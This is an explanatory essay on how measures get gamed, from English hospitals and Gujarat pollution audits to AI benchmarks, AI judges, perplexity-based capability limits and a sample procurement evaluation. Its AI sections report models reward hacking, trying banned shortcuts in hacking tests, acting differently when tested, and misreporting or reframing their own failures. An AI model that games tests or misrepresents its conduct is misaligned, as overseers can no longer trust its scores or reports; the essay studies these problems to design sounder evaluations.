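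### How well other remedies have been tested

Few remedies have been tested as well as the one in Gujarat. Manheim presents many remedies as design principles, but supports them with reasoning and examples rather than trials.

| Remedy | Best evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors with random backchecks | Randomised experiment | Far fewer false reports, less pollution |
| A price on each unit of pollution instead of a fixed limit | Randomised experiment | Lower emissions; gaming not measured |
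| Outside exam markers | Trial in some schools before others | Altered marks almost disappeared |
| Automated pollution monitors | Readings before and after the switch | Earlier readings had been too low |
| Weaker rewards and penalties | Comparison of countries | Longer waits; effect on gaming unclear |
| An unrewarded second measure | Comparison of two tests | Reveals inflation but does not stop it |
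| Inspection by people | Cases that inspectors uncovered | Can reveal gaming; no controlled test |
| Several measures, growth measures, secret criteria | Argument and examples | No controlled test |

#### Outside scorers and surprise checks

Like the Gujarat reforms, New York's central marking of the Regents exams and China's automated air monitors took the job of recording results away from people with a stake in them. This costs money, and outsiders can acquire a stake too, as monitoring firms in China may have done by selling services to the cities they monitored.

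A government can also benefit from favourable figures. Soviet supervisors, judged by the same numbers as the factories they oversaw, ignored or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood suspected that English ministers were similarly reluctant to look for it, and described the lack of systematic checks on hospital data as an "audit hole". They wanted an independent body to check whether reported improvements were real and what had got worse elsewhere as a result.

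Surprise makes a small number of checks go further. If an auditor files ten false reports and each has a 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one is checked is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

The American air monitors that ran one day in six sampled almost as large a share of days, but polluters could see from the published calendar which days would not be monitored. Checks are hard to keep unpredictable, however. Visits by people who talk to staff can uncover things that a statistical check would miss. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely visited without staff giving them a useful tip-off. The health inspectorate found much of the evidence of gaming in English hospitals and ambulance services through such visits.

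Inspectors' judgements are harder to turn into a score, and Manheim warns that people may flatter those who rate them or try to look busy. Inspection also takes skilled staff time on both sides.

#### Second measures and several measures

A second measure such as NAEP, the American national test, stays useful only while nobody has much to gain from doing well on it. Manheim gives the example of England's phonics check, which began as a way to find children at risk of reading problems and became a way to grade schools.

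Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among doctors' patients. Applied to the old records, this monitoring would have identified him by 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood argue that he would probably have stayed below the monitoring threshold if he had known it.

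Adding measures to the target itself is meant to protect work that would otherwise not count. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's rating, art and science count for nothing, and even a rough measure of them gives the school some reason to keep teaching them. However, Manheim points out that testing more subjects does not help if students cheat on the tests. A long list of measures can also omit what matters most. The English star ratings used about 50 measures, but researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

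#### Growth measures and weaker rewards

Replacing a pass rate with a measure of each pupil's progress gives a school credit for raising a mark from 20 to 50, not just from 58 to 60. But the score becomes less reliable, because a gain combines the chance errors of two tests. If chance typically moves a school's average by 3 points each year, it moves the gain by about 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. Basing each year's target on the previous year's result also creates a ratchet effect, which a study cited by Bevan and Hood found in English health service cost targets in the 1990s.

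An experiment in Surat tested another way to avoid a cut-off. Researchers and officials randomly assigned half of 344 factories to a market in emissions permits, where each extra unit of dust cost a factory money whether or not it was near a legal limit. Factories in the market cut emissions by 20 to 30% compared with those under the ordinary rules, according to J-PAL. Both groups had continuous monitors, so the difference came from the market rather than better measurement. Factories in such a market still have a reason to tamper with their monitors.

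Weaker rewards reduce the temptation to game, as the multitask model predicts, but they can also reduce useful effort. In the English hospitals that Propper and colleagues studied, pressure increased both admissions and removals, so easing it would probably have reduced both. Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching an adequate level instead of the highest possible score, but they may stop improving once they reach that level.

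He also suggests keeping some measures for feedback only. A manager can use sales figures to find the best performers and ask them to help the weakest, without paying anyone a bonus. If even the best available measure would do more harm than good, he would drop it.

### Fairness and paperwork

Bevan and Hood propose making the details of assessment less predictable. Manheim goes further and considers secret measures and measures chosen after the work is done. The obvious objection is that judging people by rules they cannot see is unfair. Someone could lose a job over a standard they had no chance to meet, and a manager who picks the criteria afterwards could favour a friend.

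Bevan and Hood answer that a process can be open even when its next result is unknown. They would publish how the assessment works and, afterwards, what the assessors looked at. Pupils already accept something similar in exams, where they know the syllabus but not the questions, and drivers may know where speed cameras stand but not which of them are switched on.

This answers the objection to surprise sampling better than the objection to secret goals. A hospital told to provide good care, but not which kinds will count, has little guidance on how to divide its staff. As safeguards for choosing measures afterwards, Manheim proposes publishing the full list of possible measures in advance, limiting the later choice to weighting them or dropping some, and having an uninvolved third party make it. He accepts that delayed or uncertain feedback motivates people less, and that public authorities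 have a heavier duty to be fair than private firms. People also leak hidden measures or work them out, so the measures need replacing regularly, as exam questions do.

The other objection is that more measures and checks mean more paperwork. English hospitals had reason to complain, since one researcher had counted nearly 20 regulators and assessors besides the main ones. Yet all of these bodies together still left an "audit hole", a gap in the checking of reported data. Bevan and Hood objected to what the inspectors examined, and a government could address that by reassigning some inspectors to check data.

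Manheim recommends matching the effort put into preventing gaming to the stakes, and asking how people might game a measure before introducing it. For example, a teacher who gives marks for asking questions in class, because pupils who ask questions learn more, could foresee without an audit that some pupils would ask pointless ones. When the stakes justify a check, most of the cost may be in doing the original measurement properly. In Gujarat, the new auditors' fee was 21,000 rupees more per plant than the old one, excluding backchecks, and much of the increase paid for samples that auditors should already have been taking.

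## What the cases imply for AI evaluation

English hospitals, Atlanta's schools and the buyers of essay-scoring software all relied on numbers that stood for something else. Thomas and Uminsky use cases like these to argue that relying on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI. Hospitals treated patients long before anyone set them targets, but developers train a neural network from the start to lower a number called the cost function. Goodhart's law is therefore a risk in every trained model.

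One of their AI examples is YouTube, which treated watch time as a sign that viewers were happy with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube. Another example, which involved no gaming, comes from researchers who used a model to look for predictors of stroke in medical records. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors. The records showed who had been to a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model had largely identified people who use health care a lot.

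Thomas and Uminsky propose that evaluators use several metrics and avoid combining them into one score, add qualitative accounts from people who use the system, and involve the people it will affect, including in the choice of metrics. They support these proposals with examples, such as a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, not with trials. England's star ratings combined about 50 targets into a single score, which Thomas and Uminsky warn against.

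Both the developer and the model can game an AI evaluation. A developer who wants a high score can choose what to train on and which results to report. A model can get a high score in a way nobody intended, because training rewarded the score. Keeping the test secret stops the developer from training on its questions, but the model may still find a shortcut.

### Leaked questions and selected results

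A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score and compare AI models. Many benchmarks are public, and language models learn from text gathered from the web, so a model may have met the questions and answers before the test, like the pupil who saw the spelling list the night before. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked, that the model gets all of those right, and that it can solve a share s of the others. Then

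score = c + (1 − c) × s

If a fifth of the questions have leaked, a model that can solve 60% of them unaided scores 68%, and one that can solve 30% scores 44%. The weaker model gains more, so leaks also make models look more alike than they are.

Mistakes in a benchmark can reveal that a model has seen the answers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A higher score would require the model to reproduce wrong answers from the key. Keeping questions private is a more general safeguard. AutomationBench, a test of office tasks by the software company Zapier, has 600 public tasks, but its official leaderboard uses a separate private set. EvalScope's *automation bench* therefore describes scores on the public tasks as only "directional".

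Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

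Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Let each version's score be its true level plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and assume that the noise follows the normal distribution. The best of n scores lies below a given point only if all n do, which happens with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where x is the distance from the true level in units of σ and Φ is the normal distribution function. With φ for the normal density, the expected best score is above the true level by

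σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

In a simulation of the Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a lead that large would win about 64% of votes against its rival. If the versions were all equal, the gain would require noise with a standard deviation of about 65 points, so some of the gain may reflect real differences between them. Choosing a better version is legitimate, but its published score also includes the luck that helped it win. Collecting new votes on that version would remove this luck on average.

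Scores also depend on the test settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles presented as unfamiliar games. According to the organisers' results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to the provider and 70.3% with the standard software. The organisers published both figures, so nobody was misled, but a reader who saw only one could not compare it fairly with another company's score.

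When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. This may have favoured Fable, whose average would have been about 7% lower if those nine tasks had counted as zero.

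### Models that take shortcuts

*Reward hacking* is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky mention a program for the board game Go that learned to pass its turn forever because the rules of the exercise allowed it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured something similar in tests of hacking skill, in which models search for a hidden "flag" within set limits. It counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the flag by a shortcut that was banned or outside the task. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. With that many runs, chance typically moves a rate of 12% by about 1.5 points, so the order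 of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the Claude model is probably real.

A count of forbidden actions misses behaviour that breaks no rule. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

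Evaluators can instead remove the shortcut and run the test again. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed from an Anthropic benchmark of judgement in AI safety research, newer models do worse than older ones and some OpenAI models do worse than chance. He suggests that the answers may be partly matters of opinion. A score below chance fits that view, because a model that only lacked the skill would do about as well as guessing.

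Some models also act differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie for the top score. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

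The hand grading is an audit test for the index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method in an earlier round. A score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfies, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessors of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led that round with an average of 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit in an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. An automatic check that the experiment had run and the report was complete could have missed this.

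These results do not show that anyone gamed the index. The models may be better at the kind of task that benchmarks contain, just as pupils may really improve at what their state has chosen to teach. The hand-graded scores are also imprecise. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the earlier round had 11 tasks. If those tasks were equally weighted, failing one completely would lower a model's score by about 9 points.

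A single index can also hide differences between benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing software would have picked the wrong one. The benchmarks also need checking. Epoch reviewed eight of them in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

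In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can grade them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Some of the data behind this argument comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. In October the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These figures support Naam's view that real work is harder than benchmarks suggest, but they also show fast progress. They are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, not an independent audit.

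### AI judges

Grading by hand is slow, so evaluators often use one language model to grade another's output. These judges share some faults with automated essay scorers. Earlier research found that they favoured longer answers, and GPT-4.1 gave full marks to 19 of the 20 essays it had written.

A small bias in the judge can decide a ranking. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one always writes more, and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. The wordier model would lead by about 70 points on the Arena's scale. If its developer then trains the next version to score well with the same judge, the answers will get even longer.

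Evaluators can measure a judge's bias before they rely on it. They can give it pairs of answers that differ only in padding, much as ETS researchers altered GRE essays and scored them again, and count how often it picks the padded one. To detect a bias toward its own output, they can compare its choices with those of people who do not know which model wrote each answer. A judge that passes both tests may still miss the same errors as the models it judges, if developers trained them all on similar text. E-rater's high marks for BABEL's nonsense showed that a machine grader can badly misjudge text unlike the essays it was trained on.

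### Perplexity as a limit on capability

AI companies are now discussing a use of perplexity that would carry much higher stakes than a place on a leaderboard. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they adopt common limits on their models, measured by perplexity, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits of this kind, using the same measure.

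Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into N *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was about 0.91. If that figure uses natural logarithms, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, or 47%.

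Perplexity still separates the newest models, whereas most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same hardware.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply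 from IT之家, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. Unlike in most of the other cases, a company under a limit gains by looking worse, so the closest parallel is the Soviet manager who held back output. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss rises but the finished model is no weaker. Leaked test text would be less of a worry, because a model that had memorised it would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner.

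Even honest companies can report figures that do not match, because they divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. One splits it into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, and the other into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.125 each. Both have a total loss of 225, but the second looks 25% worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by bytes instead:

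bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then get 0.32. Microsoft could already compare its newest base model directly with OpenAI's, because the two models use the same tokens and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text. The Microsoft model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a test text that an outside body keeps secret.

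Kaplan's last objection fits the multitask model. He argues that if companies limit only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people did not intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use the pause to find better training methods.

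Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure that it does. Companies under a limit would also have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

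Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements" and concedes that reasoning techniques can raise a model's ability without changing its perplexity, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors stationed inside the companies. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and supplied the capability scores in the table, so someone else should check them. But the argument that a limit on loss would miss o3 depends only on the widely accepted fact that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5.

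### Who chooses and pays the auditors

If each AI company chose and paid the outside auditors that Kaplan wants, the arrangement would be the same as the one in Gujarat, where auditors invented readings. An AI auditor who reports bad news could lose the client and find few others to replace it. The companies could instead copy the Gujarat reforms by paying auditors from a common fund and having their work rechecked without warning. But few people may have the skills to audit AI, and a company will not want an auditor who worked for a rival last month to see its secrets. Assigning auditors at random from a cleared list, with a waiting period between clients, would ease some of the concern about secrecy.

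An auditor also needs to be able to publish the evidence. From August to October 2026, METR had deep access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could black out any non-public information. Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was allowed to say so, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

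Outsiders can verify even less when there is no auditor. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. The post still concludes that there was a delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Penalties for false statements can therefore partly substitute for an auditor, provided that somebody can eventually discover the truth.

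### Where the comparison with people fails

The comparison works well for developers, who are people with careers and competitors. It is less reliable for models.

Penalties work differently on models than on people. A teacher who sees a colleague dismissed for altering answers may decide not to risk it. Penalising a model for cheating during training changes its weights, and the change depends on which cases the developer catches. If a monitor catches only clumsy shortcuts, training may remove those and leave the subtle ones. Appeals to duty, which limited gaming among Bevan and Hood's "honest triers", may have no counterpart in AI. Developers train models to follow rules, but AISI's results suggest that a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence that the training succeeded.

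Training a model to do better on a measured task may also improve its unmeasured work. Training on mathematics, for example, may make it better at programming, whereas an hour that a clinic spends on one patient is not available for others. Evaluators have to check case by case whether unmeasured work improves along with the scores.

AI models are easier to test than hospitals in one respect. An evaluator can run the same model a thousand times, with no memory carried over between runs, and change one detail of the task to see what happens, which nobody can do with a hospital. But a shortcut that a model has learned can appear wherever anyone uses the model, while a bad habit in one clinic harms that clinic's patients.

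### A design for one evaluation

Suppose a city wants to buy an AI agent to fix bugs in its software, and five developers are competing for the contract. All of them quote high scores on a public benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether a fix works.

The city awards the contract based on how many of 200 real faults the agent fixes to the standard it expects of its own programmers. There is no pass mark, so every additional good fix counts, and crashed or refused tasks count as failures. All agents get the same tools and budget, and each developer registers one version in advance. If an agent can fix 60% of faults, chance typically moves its score by about 3.5 percentage points. A developer who could enter ten equally good versions with independent errors and use the best score would gain about 5 points by luck (1.54 × 3.5).

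The faults come from the past three months, and the city has never published them. It holds back another 50 faults for retesting the winner. The automatic tests are on a separate computer, where the agent can't read or change them.

Programmers from outside the city grade the fixes without knowing which agent wrote them. The developers pay equal entry fees into a fund. A university assigns the graders at random and pays them a fixed rate. Other graders regrade a fifth of the fixes, and the university drops anyone whose grades often differ widely from theirs. At half an hour per fix, grading 1,000 fixes takes 500 hours and regrading takes another 100. An AI judge may flag fixes for a closer look but does not set any grades.

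For every run, the city records any forbidden actions the agent took, any other features its fix broke, how much the agent cost to run, and how many hours staff spent checking and repairing the result. It publishes these alongside the score instead of including them in it. The staff who will use the agent help choose what to record.

The results for two of the agents might look like this.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
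|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, automatic tests | 82% | 74% |
| City's faults, automatic tests | 70% | 72% |
| City's faults, accepted by graders | 50% | 65% |
| Runs with a forbidden action | 12% | 1% |
| Staff hours per 100 faults | 90 | 40 |

A leads by 8 points on the public benchmark but trails by 15 in the grading, and that 15-point gap is about three times what chance typically produces with 200 faults. A's score drops by 12 points from the benchmark to the city's own faults, and B's by only 2. If the city's faults were just harder, both scores should have dropped by similar amounts, so A's developer may have trained on the public tasks or on others like them. A loses another 20 points because programmers reject fixes that passed the automatic tests. Some of these fixes may be reward hacking, such as code that gives the right answer only in the cases a test is likely to check, and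 the graders' notes would show how many.

Developers now aim to win the graders' approval, and by the next round they will have learned what graders like. The city therefore needs one more measure, with no reward attached to it. Six months after the purchase, a team that did not help choose the agent should count how many accepted fixes programmers have had to undo. If that number rises from one contract to the next while the graders' scores improve, the city should change how it grades. It should not write the number into the contract, because the supplier would then benefit from fixes whose faults appear only after the six-month count.
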